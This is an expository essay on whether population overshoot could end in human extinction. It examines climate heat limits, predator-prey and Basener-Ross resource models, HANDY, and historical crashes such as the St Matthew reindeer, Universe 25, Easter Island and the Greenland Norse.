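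Some damage would continue even after emissions stopped, because an ice sheet takes centuries to melt. A shrinking population can therefore enter overshoot if the Earth's capacity falls faster. For example, if 10.3 billion people lived on an Earth that could support 12 billion, and their numbers fell by 0.5% a year, there would be 6.2 billion after a century. If delayed damage had halved the capacity to 6 billion by then, the population would exceed it for the first time.

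### How much of the Earth could become too hot

Extreme heat is the most plausible way for people to make large parts of the planet uninhabitable. The body cools itself by sweating, which fails when the air is both hot and humid. Sherwood and Huber, whose work is the basis for the 12°C limit on waste heat, used a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of 35°C as the threshold for survival. Even a healthy person resting in the shade would die after about six hours at that level. In laboratory tests that Daniel Vecellio and colleagues published in 2022, young adults in humid air began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C, so dangerous conditions would spread at less warming than Sherwood and Huber assumed.

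How hot the Earth could get depends on its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Kemp puts the chance of at least 4.5°C at 18%, which seems too high because the IPCC's range leaves only about a one-in-six chance of exceeding even 4°C. He also cites an estimate that 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 425 today, would give a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming by the end of the century, though he notes that newer evidence lowers this slightly.

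In one simple model, warming is much greater because the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million. Losing them adds about 8°C to the roughly 6°C that this much carbon dioxide would already have caused at a typical sensitivity, for a total of about 14°C. The heat would then be deadly for part of the year in the regions where most people live. But emissions would have to stay very high for a century or more, and Kemp accepts that cheap renewable energy has made the highest emissions scenario increasingly unlikely.

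People could still live near the poles and on high ground. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than it is now, and forests grew inside the Arctic Circle. Five per cent of today's land is an area about the size of Australia. If only that much remained habitable and it supported ten people per square kilometre, less than a fifth of the present average, 75 million people could live there. A runaway greenhouse effect would leave nowhere habitable, but the IPCC reported in 2009 that human activity has virtually no chance of causing one. Kemp thinks newer models of clouds make this slightly less certain.

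Writers disagree about whether warming could kill everyone. The environmental writer Mark Lynas thinks that 5 or 6°C could lead to human extinction, while the journalist David Wallace-Wells expects people to survive any warming we can foresee. Kemp finds Lynas more convincing because Lynas relies on the geological record, and one study suggests that warming of about 5.2°C would cause a mass extinction of other species. But the extinction of other species is weak evidence about people, who live on every continent and can change what they eat and where they grow it.

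Kemp's better point against Ord is that people might not survive even if the Earth stayed habitable. Ord asked whether warming could make the whole Earth uninhabitable and decided that it probably could not. Carrying capacity is the number of people a hotter Earth could feed once they had adapted to it, but hunger, disease and war could kill people before they had moved north and learned to farm there.

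## When a population crash reaches zero in mathematical models

A population crash ends in extinction only if deaths keep exceeding births when hardly anyone is left. That depends on how the survivors and their food supply affect each other. Mathematical models help because every assumption has to appear in an equation. Most describe one population living on one renewable resource, usually on Easter Island, where many writers believed people cut down the forest and then starved. Archaeologists now dispute that story, but the equations still show which assumptions make a crash end in extinction.

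In these models, "collapse" can mean that everyone dies or that a billion people remain. Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, surveyed about thirty articles and found that none of the modelling studies defined the word.

### Harvests that shrink with the resource

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, treated people as predators and the island's forest and soil as their prey. If S is the stock of the resource and L the number of people, their model comes down to

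dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − qLS,

dL/dt = L(φqS − m).

The stock S regrows logistically at a rate r towards a maximum K. Each person harvests qS, where q combines how productive harvesting is with how much time people spend on it. If the stock halves, so does each person's harvest. Without a harvest, the population would shrink at the rate m, and φ measures how strongly food raises births or lowers deaths.

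The population stops changing when φqS = m, which gives a resting stock of S* = m/(φq). Putting this into the first equation gives the resting population, L* = (r/q)(1 − S*/K). Brander and Taylor chose values per decade that seemed reasonable for the island: r = 0.04, K = 12,000, m = 0.1, φ = 4 and q = 0.000004. The stock then settles at 6,250 units and the population at about 4,800.

In the Easter Island simulation, the population takes a long time to settle. Forty settlers become about 10,000 people after 900 years, but they thin the forest so much that numbers fall to about 3,800 by 1722, when Dutch ships arrived. After that, the population would return to 4,800 in ever smaller swings. The overshoot is large because the forest grows back slowly. Easter Island's palm needed 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, compared with seven to ten for the common palms elsewhere in Polynesia. With a faster-growing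 forest, the population levels off almost smoothly.

The population can't die out after such an overshoot, because fewer people are left to harvest the forest and each of them harvests less from a thinner stock. The forest recovers, and once it passes 6,250 units, births exceed deaths again. Pressure eases in a similar way in World3, which keeps its population above zero. Brander and Taylor proved that any starting population settles above zero as long as the untouched resource is larger than S*. If it is smaller, everyone dies, but growth is not the cause. Even the first settlers would have too little food to replace themselves, so their numbers would fall from the day they landed.

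The population can still settle at a very small size. More productive harvesting lets people survive on a smaller resource stock, but a small stock produces little new growth for them to share.

| Harvest per hour of work, compared with Brander and Taylor's value | Resting stock | Resting population |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6,250 | 4,800 |
| 2 times | 3,125 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 625 | 950 |
| 100 times | 63 | 100 |

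One epidemic or bad winter could wipe out a population of a hundred people. The population would also swing below its final level before settling there. A model in which the population never reaches zero may therefore describe a society that would die out in practice.

Wolcott and Conrad object in *Agroecology of an Island Economy* that a model that spirals towards a steady population is wrong for an island where the population peaks and then declines permanently. The equations have to be changed to produce a permanent decline.

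### A fixed take per person

The mathematicians Bill Basener and David Ross made such a change in 2005. They measured the resource R by the number of people it can support, so that R acts as a carrying capacity that people can use up:

dP/dt = aP(1 − P/R),

dR/dt = cR(1 − R/K) − hP.

Here P is the population, a its growth rate when food is plentiful, c the rate at which a sparse resource regrows, and K the size of the untouched resource. The important term, hP, means that each person takes a fixed amount h of the resource every year, however little is left.

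At a resting point neither quantity changes. The first equation then requires P = R. Substituting R for P in the second gives cR(1 − R/K) = hR, and dividing by cR gives 1 − R/K = h/c. The resting point is therefore

R = P = K(1 − h/c).

This level is positive only if h is less than c. Take a = 0.03, c = 0.02 and K = 10 billion. With h = 0.01, the population settles at 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 billion. With h = 0.03, the formula gives minus 5 billion, so the population has no level at which it could settle.

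The population has to fall to zero instead. Suppose a growing population has just reached the number the resource can support, so P = R. People now take 3% of the resource each year, while it regrows by less than 2%. The resource shrinks, leaving P larger than R, so the population shrinks too. But P can't fall below R, because whenever it comes back down to R the same thing happens again. From then on the resource loses at least 1% a year, and the population follows it down. The table starts with 1 billion people and an untouched resource.

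| Year | Population if h = 0.01 | Population if h = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 50 | 3.3 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 100 | 6.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 150 | 6.8 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 200 | 6.1 billion | 50 million |
| 250 | 5.5 billion | 80,000 |
| 300 | 5.2 billion | about 1 |

The population that survives and the one that dies out are almost the same size for the first fifty years, so a census would hardly help predict which will survive. Both overshoot, and the surviving population peaks at about 6.9 billion before falling back towards 5 billion.

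A harvest below c does not guarantee survival either. Güngör, Llibre and Pantazi (2020), in *Darboux integrability and dynamics of the Basener-Ross population model*, worked out every kind of behaviour the equations allow. Their results show that the resting point is stable only if 2h is less than a + c. Suppose a = 0.01, c = 0.05 and h = 0.04. There is a resting point at 2 billion, but 2h is 0.08 and a + c is only 0.06, so any disturbance grows until the population dies out. This happens because a also controls how fast the population falls when food is short. If a is small, the population falls too slowly and uses up the resource. Güngör and colleagues also note that the population can reach exactly zero in a finite time, instead of only approaching it. This happens if h exceeds both a and c.

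Like Brander and Taylor's model, this one produces a rise and fall resembling the traditional history of Easter Island. This resemblance is weak evidence for either model. Merico describes a related model in which he and Gunnar Brandt could produce a sudden collapse, a stable society that European diseases later destroyed, or a long, slow decline. They could switch between these histories by adjusting only seven parameters, all within fairly small ranges.

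### Whether people would keep taking as much

A fixed harvest is realistic while a resource is only moderately scarce, because hungry people work harder for their food and fishing fleets with sonar can keep up their catches as fish become rarer. Some later versions of Brander and Taylor's model allow for this. Pezzey and Anderies, for example, added a minimum amount that each person needs, so the harvest no longer falls in proportion to the stock.

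But people can only work so much harder. In Brander and Taylor's model, they spend 40% of their working time on food. If they spent all of it on food, they could harvest two and a half times as much from the same stock, so they could keep their harvest steady until the stock had fallen by 60%. After that, the harvest would have to shrink, and the easing that protects the population would return.

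The fixed take becomes absurd near the end of the example with h = 0.03. In year 250, the last 80,000 people are consuming a fifth of the remaining worldwide resource each year, which would require them to find and use it on every continent. In reality, plants and animals would recover wherever nobody was left to harvest them.

People also eat more than one thing. Bologna and Flores (2010), in *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse*, let trees alone determine how many people the island could support. They mention that a more sophisticated model would add a constant for fishing, but leave it out because fish were hard to catch there without boats. If the example with h = 0.03 also included a fishery that could feed 50 million people and that nobody could exhaust, the population would fall to 50 million and stop. The second food wouldn't protect the trees, because people living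 on fish could keep cutting until no trees were left. For everyone to die, people would have to exhaust every food they could live on, or lose the means of getting it.

### A resource with its own point of no return

A population can also die out because its resource stops regrowing. Taylor (2009), in *Environmental crises*, returned to the Easter Island model and replaced the resource's logistic growth with

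r(S − T)(1 − S/K).

T is a tipping point. When the stock is below T, the expression is negative, so the stock shrinks even without any harvesting. Soil erosion could have this effect on a forest, because erosion gets worse as the forest thins and makes it harder for the remaining trees to reproduce.

Taylor set T at 20% of the untouched stock. From some starting points the population then settles above zero as before, but from others it overshoots so far that it drives the stock below T, and both the resource and the people disappear. Limiting the harvest makes fewer starting points fatal. A society already heading for extinction can save itself if it cuts its harvest sharply enough, but only while the stock is above T.

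The danger begins well before the stock falls to its tipping point, T. As the stock shrinks, its yearly percentage regrowth first rises, which helps it recover, but then falls once the stock drops below √(TK), where K is the untouched stock. If T is a quarter of K, this decline begins at half of K. Taylor proved that if the resting stock is below √(TK), almost every path ends in extinction, even though the stock there is still far above T. With the values for Easter Island, T would have to be about 30% of K for this to happen, which he considers possible but not a satisfying explanation by itself.

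On an island, one forest may hold the soil, shelter the crops and supply wood for boats, so its loss could be fatal. The world has no such single resource, and any climate shift short of a runaway greenhouse effect would leave intact part of what the Earth can provide. Crops are also easier to restore than wild forests, since people can sow wheat again from a few sacks of stored seed. Taylor's result is more worrying for a region that depends on one aquifer or fishery, where people may need to leave long before the resource reaches its physical limit.

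### Births that fail in small populations

The third way a model population can reach zero is if people survive or reproduce less well when few are left. In the models so far, ten survivors with plenty of food multiply at the same rate as ten million. Real animals often do worse in small populations, where they may fail to find mates, breed with close relatives or be too few to defend themselves. Biologists call this the Allee effect after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish in poisoned water lived longer in groups than alone.

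A common way to write the strong form of the effect is

dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K),

where A is the smallest number that can sustain itself. Let r be 2%, A be 1,000 and K be very large. A population of 2,000 then grows by 40 a year, while one of 500 shrinks by 5 a year and keeps shrinking until nobody is left. With this term in the model, a crash no longer has to kill everyone. It only has to bring the population below A.

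Bologna and Flores used the same idea without changing their equations. Their model settles above zero, but they count a society as lost if the resting population is too small to be viable. If the untouched forest could support far more people than this minimum, the condition is roughly

αN_min ≥ r′,

where α is the share of the forest that each person removes in a year, r′ is the forest's regrowth rate and N_min is the smallest viable population. A society dies out, in other words, if even the fewest people who could keep it going would cut trees faster than they grow back.

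For humanity, the size of each group whose members can reach one another matters, rather than the world total. A crash that left 830,000 people in one river valley would leave them far above the threshold in this example. If it left them in thousands of isolated bands of a hundred, every band could be below it. People can walk, sail and send messages, so bands need not stay isolated, and the effect is therefore weaker for humans than for most animals. These equations can't determine how few people would be enough, because that depends on biology.

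### Starving within reach of plenty

Equations for total population assume that everyone can reach all the food. *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* (Stevenson, 2021) drops this assumption by simulating individuals, or "agents", on a grid of 2,500 cells. Each cell holds up to four units of food and regrows one unit per turn. In the harsher version, every agent must eat four units a turn, so the grid can feed 625 agents indefinitely. Agents can see and move six cells along a row or column, and they reproduce asexually if a neighbouring cell is free.

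Populations bred fastest when newborn agents could reproduce at once and did so whenever they had room, and all 100 of these runs ended in extinction by the fifth turn. Making agents wait one turn before reproducing lengthened the population swings, but most of 1,000 such runs still ended in extinction within a few hundred turns. Populations that grew by only about 10% a turn settled near the number the grid could feed.

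Stevenson followed one population that survived 15 troughs over 160 turns, then died out when the total amount of food was at its highest. The agents had spread outwards in a wave that stripped each cell it crossed. In earlier waves, a few had stayed behind where the food was growing back, and they started the next generation. In the last wave nobody stayed behind, and the final agents starved in an empty patch because the full cells were just too far away.

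"Collapse" here means that every agent dies, but the result depends on the model's world being tiny. Only a few agents were alive at each trough, so bad luck could kill them all. On a planet with thousands of separate regions, the same bad luck would have to strike everywhere at once. Unlike the agents, people can also carry food to the hungry and see further than six cells. People also breed slowly compared with their crops. Crops regrow within a year, while even the Hutterites' population grew by only about 4% a year. The comparison is less reassuring for forests and soils, which may need centuries to recover.

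Movement can protect a population too. Merico reports that when Bálint Takács and colleagues let trees spread across a simulated Easter Island, the whole system became more stable. Seeds from surviving groves could restock the bare land.

### HANDY and its extension

In 2014 Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published the HANDY ("Human and Nature Dynamics") model. It divides society into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who live on what the commoners produce. It also lets people store wealth, so the population can keep growing for a while after natural resources have begun to decline.

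In the HANDY model, society can collapse in two ways. It may use up nature, after which everyone starves. Or the elites may take so much that the commoners starve while nature is still productive, and the elites then starve because nobody is left to work. In the worst runs both groups fall to zero, so "collapse" means extinction, but the 2014 paper also used the word for falls from which the population later recovers. The second kind of collapse requires that elites never work, even to avoid starving. Naghmeh Akhavan and James Yorke found in 2020 that letting some elites become commoners can prevent it.

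*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) removes the original HANDY model's social classes and adds a stock of non-renewable resources, such as fuel. "Collapse" here means a population of zero. In the simplest case, each person consumes a fixed amount γ and can gather at most h from renewable resources. If γ is greater than h, the population dies out however much fuel it starts with. Tripling the fuel raises the peak population and delays extinction. If γ is only slightly greater than h, the decline is so slow that people living through it might think their numbers had stabilised.

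This result is less alarming than it sounds, because such a society could never have lived on renewable resources, even when nature was untouched, whereas humanity did so for nearly all of its history. Badoual and colleagues also explain that γ is what a society needs to function, rather than what a body needs to stay alive, and people could lower it by spending less on health, education or security. In these runs the population dies out because its consumption never adjusts.

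Gathering too much can also be fatal. If there are x people and y units of renewable resources, each person gathers hy/(x + y), where h is a constant. This amount stays the same when x and y both fall to a tenth of their former size, so a few survivors can keep depleting the remaining resources at the same proportional rate as a large population did. This is a less extreme version of Basener and Ross's fixed take, and it has the same weakness on a planet where most of the land would be empty.

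Badoual and colleagues then let people damage nature's capacity C, which is 1 when nature is untouched. If the damage heals as the population shrinks, even after a delay, the population can recover. If it never heals, the population may die out. Their runs show that this depends on how close the society already was to the threshold for survival, although they call extinction inevitable in their summary. With fixed consumption, survival requires C to be greater than h − γ. In their featured example, h is 1.9 and γ is 1, so losing just over a tenth of nature's capacity is enough to kill everyone. In another example, h is 1 and γ is 0.6, so extinction would require a loss of 60%.

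They also tested late rescues. In one run, a sharp cut in harvesting shortly before the end let nature recover, but the people still died out because they went on consuming as much as before. When they cut both harvesting and consumption at that moment, the population survived, though a slightly later rescue would have failed. The survivors could even return to their old habits of harvesting and consumption later, because there were far fewer of them by then.

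### A chance of less than 10%

The most widely reported prediction from this family of models is that humanity has less than a 10% chance of avoiding collapse. It comes from Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, who applied Bologna and Flores's equations to the world's forests:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR)),

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/K) − αNR.

N is the world's population, R the area of forest, and β the number of people each square kilometre of forest can support. The population rises, peaks and then falls as the forest shrinks. Bologna and Aquino call the peak the "no-return point".

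In the model, humanity escapes only if it learns to use the Sun's whole energy output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before its population peaks. The paper assumes that energy use grows at random intervals, at a pace based on computer power doubling every two years. Reaching the Sun's output would then take about 180 years on average. With β = 700, the population peaks after 130 years, and fewer than 10% of the simulated histories reach the energy target in time. With β = 170, which the paper treats as more realistic, none do.

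Bologna and Aquino say the collapse could end in either a small, steady population or extinction, but with their own numbers the equations lead to a steady population. In the model, each person removes a trillionth of the forest a year (α = 10⁻¹²), the forest regrows by 0.1% a year, and its original area was 60 million square kilometres. With these values, Bologna and Flores's formula gives a steady population of 0.9 to 1 billion, depending on β. An Allee effect could turn this into extinction only if the smallest viable human population were about a billion, the world's population around 1800.

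The prediction of collapse is not credible either. With β = 170 and a starting population of 6 billion in 2000, the model predicts a peak of about 6.1 billion around 2022, but the population is now 8.3 billion and still rising. The model also ties carrying capacity to forest area alone, although much of the food supply grows on land that farmers have cleared of forest. Any history in which the population peaks before humanity captures the Sun's energy also counts as a failure under the model's definition.

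In *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021), the same two researchers let the population growth rate fall by about 1.7% each year, as it has since 1960. With β = 700, which means that today's forests could support 28 billion people, this raises the chance of avoiding collapse from 10–20% to as much as 95%. With β below 600, the chance remains very low, so the better odds depend on a very large carrying capacity.

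They depend just as much on the assumed growth in energy use. If energy use kept growing at 2% a year, as it has in recent decades, humanity would need about 1,600 years to reach the Sun's full output, far longer than the model allows before the population peaks. So neither the 10% nor the 95% is a usable estimate of humanity's chances. But the change from one to the other shows how sensitive these models are to the assumption that birth rates never fall.

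## What past crashes of animals and people show

In the models, a crash ends in extinction only under certain conditions, such as when people keep taking as much of a resource as before even though little is left, or when small groups fail to reproduce. Past crashes show how often these conditions arise in real populations. Most of the well-known cases come from islands, so applying them to all of humanity requires explaining why the Earth is like an island.

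### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard landed 29 young reindeer, 24 females and 5 males, on St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 332 square kilometres in the Bering Sea, as a food reserve for the 19 men at a new radio station. The men soon left without shooting any. The reindeer had no predators and thick mats of lichen to eat. The biologist David Klein put the herd at 1,350 in 1957 and counted 6,000 in 1963, which meant it had grown by an average of 32% a year since 1944. When he returned in 1966, he found skeletons across the tundra and 42 living reindeer.

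According to the Geophysical Institute's *When reindeer paradise turned purgatory*, 41 of the survivors were female, the only male had abnormal antlers, and there were no fawns. A later winter expedition, described in *Winter Observations of Mammals and Birds, St. Matthew Island*, found 32 large animals that seemed in good condition. They had enough food but probably no fertile male, a clear example of the Allee effect. The last female died in 1981, according to US Geological Survey information relayed by Island Innovation.

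Too few male reindeer survived for chance alone to explain. The skeletons included about 69 males for every 100 females, so 42 random survivors would have included about 17 males. Males use up much of their fat in the autumn mating season, which makes a hard winter more dangerous for them. Human famines also tend to kill more men than women, but by a far smaller margin.

Klein attributed the St Matthew crash mainly to food supply, acting together with the weather. People who cite the crash as a warning usually say that the herd ate its lichen and starved. *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (Miller, Barry and Calvert, 2005) concludes instead that snow and ice kept the herd from its food, and that the herd would have crashed that winter even if the lichen had been abundant. Miller, Barry and Calvert argue that a herd running out of food should raise fewer calves for several years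 before it collapses. Klein had reported such a drop, from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, but the figure of 75 seems to come from a small sample that he had earlier rejected as biased. His estimates for the whole herd in 1957 give 60, so there was no drop. Grasses and sedges had also spread where the lichen had gone.

The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes how Klein later reconstructed that winter's weather with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh. Storms blew almost constantly in February and March 1964, the wind chill reached −57°C, and the nearest weather station recorded more snow than ever before. All three believe that the storms killed animals already short of food. Both sides therefore accept that the winter set off the crash, but they disagree about whether a herd with plenty of lichen would have survived it.

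Miller and colleagues have good evidence that a population can crash without being crowded. Caribou in the Bathurst Island group in Arctic Canada declined by about 97% between 1994 and 1997, during three severe winters, although their initial density was only about a hundredth of St Matthew's. If the weather killed the same share of a herd whatever its size, growth helped the St Matthew reindeer for a time. The winter of their crash would have left only nine or ten survivors from the 1957 herd of 1,350.

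Overuse of food is a more likely cause of another crash Klein studied. *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes how two pairs of wolves, released in 1960 on an island full of deer, increased to 13 in four years. The deer became scarce, and by 1968 only one wolf remained. Some deer survived in rough country and dense cover, so the wolves were doomed before the deer were. In both cases the species was safe because most of its members lived elsewhere.

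### Universe 25

John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, wanted to know what would happen to a population that had everything except space. His paper *Death Squared* (1973) describes a pen 2.57 metres square, with walls the mice couldn't climb over and 256 nesting boxes. It had enough food for 9,500 mice, water for 6,144 and shelter for 3,840. He kept out predators, controlled the temperature, and in July 1968 put in four pairs of healthy mice. He had built similar enclosures before and called this one Universe 25.

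| Days after the start | Mice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Calhoun put in four pairs |
| 104 | – | The first litters were born, and numbers then doubled every 55 days |
| 315 | 620 | Growth slowed to a doubling every 145 days |
| 560 | 2,200 | Growth stopped |
| 600 | – | The last pup that survived was born |
| About 920 | – | The last female conceived |
| 1,444 | 122 | The survivors were too old to breed |

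In the wild, young males that fail to win a territory leave, but in the pen they couldn't, so they gathered in the middle of the floor and attacked one another. The dominant males became exhausted and stopped defending the nests. Mothers then had to fight off intruders, and they began to wound or abandon their young. Pups that grew up this way never learned to court or to raise litters. Calhoun called the males among them "the beautiful ones", because they did little but eat, sleep and groom, and had no scars. When the population peaked, a fifth of the nesting sites were still empty.

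If Calhoun was right, the harm from crowding, unlike hunger, does not ease as numbers fall. His colleague Halsey Marsden moved mice from the dying population into roomy pens, where they hardly bred, even with normal partners. Calhoun saw "no logical reason" why the same sequence should not lead to human extinction. He thought people would lose the ability to create and use ideas, much as the mice had lost the ability to raise young.

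Calhoun ran Universe 25 only once, and other researchers have not reproduced the result. *Mouse Utopia*, an online essay on reasons to doubt it, found two partial replications. In his 1966 experiment, Alexander Kessler used four strains of mice and packed them more tightly than Calhoun did. Many pups died and few females became pregnant, but the population held steady, and mice he moved to emptier pens bred again. In Hammock's main experiment in 1971, the population levelled off at a low density.

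The essay suggests that disease or inbreeding may also have caused the collapse. It says Calhoun did not check for disease, but he reported taking bacterial cultures when the pen was fullest and finding no sign of an epidemic. He could still have missed a virus or a parasite. Inbreeding alone is a weak explanation, because laboratories have bred the strain he used for many generations even though its members are almost genetically identical.

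Gwizdałła and Duś (2026), in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, simulated the pen and found that chance had a large influence. Only a few dozen of their thousands of runs came close to Calhoun's figures for day 315. Their simulation can reproduce the rough shape of the later rise and fall, but it assumes that a mouse never regains fertility lost to crowding, which Kessler's results call into question.

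Even if crowding did kill the mice, it seems to affect people differently. *The urban animal* (Ramsden, 2009) reports that the psychologist Jonathan Freedman, inspired by Calhoun, had people carry out tasks in rooms with different numbers of others and found few ill effects. Psychologists then began to separate measurable density from the feeling of being crowded, which depends on privacy and control. Calhoun himself later designed pens that helped rodents cooperate at high densities, and late in life he was dismayed that people remembered only the message that crowding is harmful.

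Hong Kong differs from Calhoun's Universe 25 mouse colony, although it is one of the most crowded places on Earth and has one of the lowest birth rates. Nearly all its babies survive, whereas the mouse population declined partly because mothers neglected their pups. Distillations' *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022) points out the same difference for rich countries generally. People in Hong Kong can also move away, which the mice could not do. Low birth rates also occur without crowding, as in Finland.

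### Easter Island

Pessimists cite Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, more often than any other human case. It covers 164 square kilometres and lies about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest inhabited island. Polynesians had settled it by about 1250, and its palm forest disappeared over the following centuries. In *Collapse* (2005), as quoted by Big Think, Jared Diamond called it the "clearest example" of a society that destroyed itself by overusing its resources. In the usual account, the population reached about 15,000, but without trees the islanders could not build good canoes and their soil washed away, and famine and war killed most of them in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there, which would mean a loss of 80 to 90%.

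Two American archaeologists, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, accept that Easter Island lost its forest but dispute that its population crashed as a result. They argue that rats that came with the settlers ate the palm nuts and kept the forest from growing back. In their view, the island never had more than a few thousand people, and the real disaster began when Europeans arrived.

Their case depends on how many people the island could feed. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where a layer of broken stone kept the soil moist and added nutrients. An earlier satellite survey put the area of these gardens at between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, but it wrongly included some roads and lava flows. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, including Hunt and Lipo, 2024) used infrared images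 that distinguish types of ground better, and found only 0.76 square kilometres.

From this they calculate that the gardens could have fed at most 3,900 people, and about 2,000 on average. Fish and other crops would raise the average to roughly 3,000, which matches the European accounts. However, their calculation uses 760 hectares, and 0.76 square kilometres is only 76. With the smaller area, the gardens could have fed no more than 390 people. The islanders must then have got most of their food elsewhere, so the survey weakens the case for 16,000 people without confirming the figure of 3,000.

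Ancient DNA provides a better test. When a population shrinks to a small number, its descendants have unusually similar DNA, and the pattern shows roughly when it shrank. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) studied the DNA of 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. It showed that the population was smallest around the time of first settlement and then grew steadily. Simulated histories in which at least half of the people died in the 1600s did not fit the DNA, so a loss of 80 to 90% is very unlikely, though a smaller fall is harder to rule out.

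Some researchers still think there were smaller declines in population. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) used radiocarbon dates to roughly estimate the population, and found several declines that it links to changes in climate and palm cover. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) used similar evidence and found no collapse. The island's many statues don't prove that its population was ever large. *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* (2025) describes an island of small, competing clans with no central authority.

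Slave raids and smallpox, not overpopulation, caused the worst recorded crash on Easter Island. In the 1860s raiders from Peru carried off a third of the islanders, and smallpox killed many of those who were left. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues put the low point at about 110 people, some 96% below earlier estimates of 3,000. The population later recovered, so neither this crash nor the one Diamond describes ended in extinction.

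### Henderson, Pitcairn and the Greenland Norse

Some human populations did disappear completely. When the mutineers from HMS *Bounty* reached Pitcairn in 1790, they found stone platforms, carvings and tools, but no people. Henderson Island, about 200 kilometres away, once had Polynesian inhabitants too, probably a few dozen at a time. The island is raised coral, with little fresh water and no stone suitable for tools.

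The archaeologist Marshall Weisler worked out how people managed to live on Henderson by studying their rubbish. The older layers contain volcanic stone from Pitcairn and pearl shell from Mangareva, a larger island about 500 kilometres beyond Pitcairn. These imports stop at around 1450 to 1500, and in later layers the islanders' blades are made from clam shell. The islanders survived for perhaps another century, and a Spanish expedition that passed in 1606 saw nobody.

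In *Collapse*, Diamond suggests that population growth on Mangareva helped to end the settlements on Pitcairn and Henderson, which had always been small. Mangareva's population had grown to several thousand, and once people had cut down most of its trees they could no longer build large canoes. Fighting broke out and the voyages ended. Mangareva's people survived, but Pitcairn and Henderson had lost their source of tools, new settlers and marriage partners. Nobody knows whether the last people on those two islands died there or sailed away.

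The Norse in Greenland lasted for more than four centuries. They came from Iceland in about 985, kept cattle and sheep along the south-western fjords, and numbered perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 at their peak. They had to import iron and most of their large timber, which they paid for with walrus ivory. In the fourteenth century this trade weakened. The Black Death killed around half of Norway's people, fewer ships came, and European buyers could get more elephant ivory. The climate was also growing colder. The northern settlement was empty by about 1400. The last written record of the southern settlement is of a wedding in 1408, and it was empty some decades later.

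There is little sign that the Norse had become too numerous. Their bones show that they adapted by eating far more seal and fish, and their numbers were probably falling long before the end. The couple who married in 1408 later lived in Iceland, so at least some people left. A net loss of ten people a year would have emptied a colony of 2,500 in 250 years without any disaster. Greenland had not become uninhabitable, because the Inuit survived the same cold. They had better boats and hunting methods and did not depend on European ships.

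Lost trade could be fatal in both places because the communities were too small to make everything they needed. The people of Flinders Island, who died out after rising seas had cut them off, may have faced the same problem. But people have lived for nearly 3,000 years on Tikopia, in the Solomon Islands, which has an area of only about five square kilometres. They traded with their neighbours, planted most of the island with useful trees and deliberately limited their numbers.

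### The Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed far more people than lived on all these islands together. Estimates of the death toll range from about a third to 60% of Europe's population. If the continent had 80 million people beforehand, 27 to 48 million died in about six years. Europe had been crowded, and a famine had killed many people in the north a generation earlier. Historians disagree about whether hunger had made people more vulnerable, but the plague also killed the rich and well fed.

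Some of the best figures come from England, where Stephen Broadberry and fellow economic historians estimate that the population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351. Further outbreaks of plague reduced it to about 1.9 million a century later, and it did not return to 4.8 million until around 1630. Europe as a whole recovered sooner, by about 1500 to 1550. Survivors had more land each and could demand higher wages, much as Malthus's argument would predict. But better living conditions could not stop the plague from returning, so the population stayed low for generations.

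The plague hit some parts of Europe harder than others. A 2022 study of ancient pollen, led by Adam Izdebski, found that farmland reverted to forest in parts of Scandinavia, France and Italy but kept expanding in much of Poland and in Ireland. People from the less affected regions could later move into emptier ones, so Europe did not need settlers from another continent.

People far from Europe also survived disasters because the harm was uneven or because they could move. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* (2026) examines an enormous eruption 7,300 years ago. Populations beside the volcano collapsed, but some fairly close to it grew. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* (2026) describes a famine that made a whole society move away. At one village the residents left most of their belongings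 behind, and at another at least 40 people died in a battle. Someone who excavated only that region might wrongly conclude that its people had died out, and the same mistake may have been made about Henderson.

### Whether the world is a continent or an island

The complete losses all happened in small, closed places, while the large, connected population fell and recovered.

| Population | Before the fall | Lowest point | Outcome | Role of population growth |
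|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reindeer on St Matthew | 6,000 | 42, later 0 | Died out | Disputed |
| Mice in Universe 25 | 2,200 | 0 | Died out | Disputed |
| People of Henderson | A few dozen | 0 | Died or left | Indirect at most |
| Greenland Norse | 2,000–3,000 | 0 | Died or left | Little sign of any |
| Easter Islanders, 1860s–70s | About 3,000 | 110 | Recovered | None |
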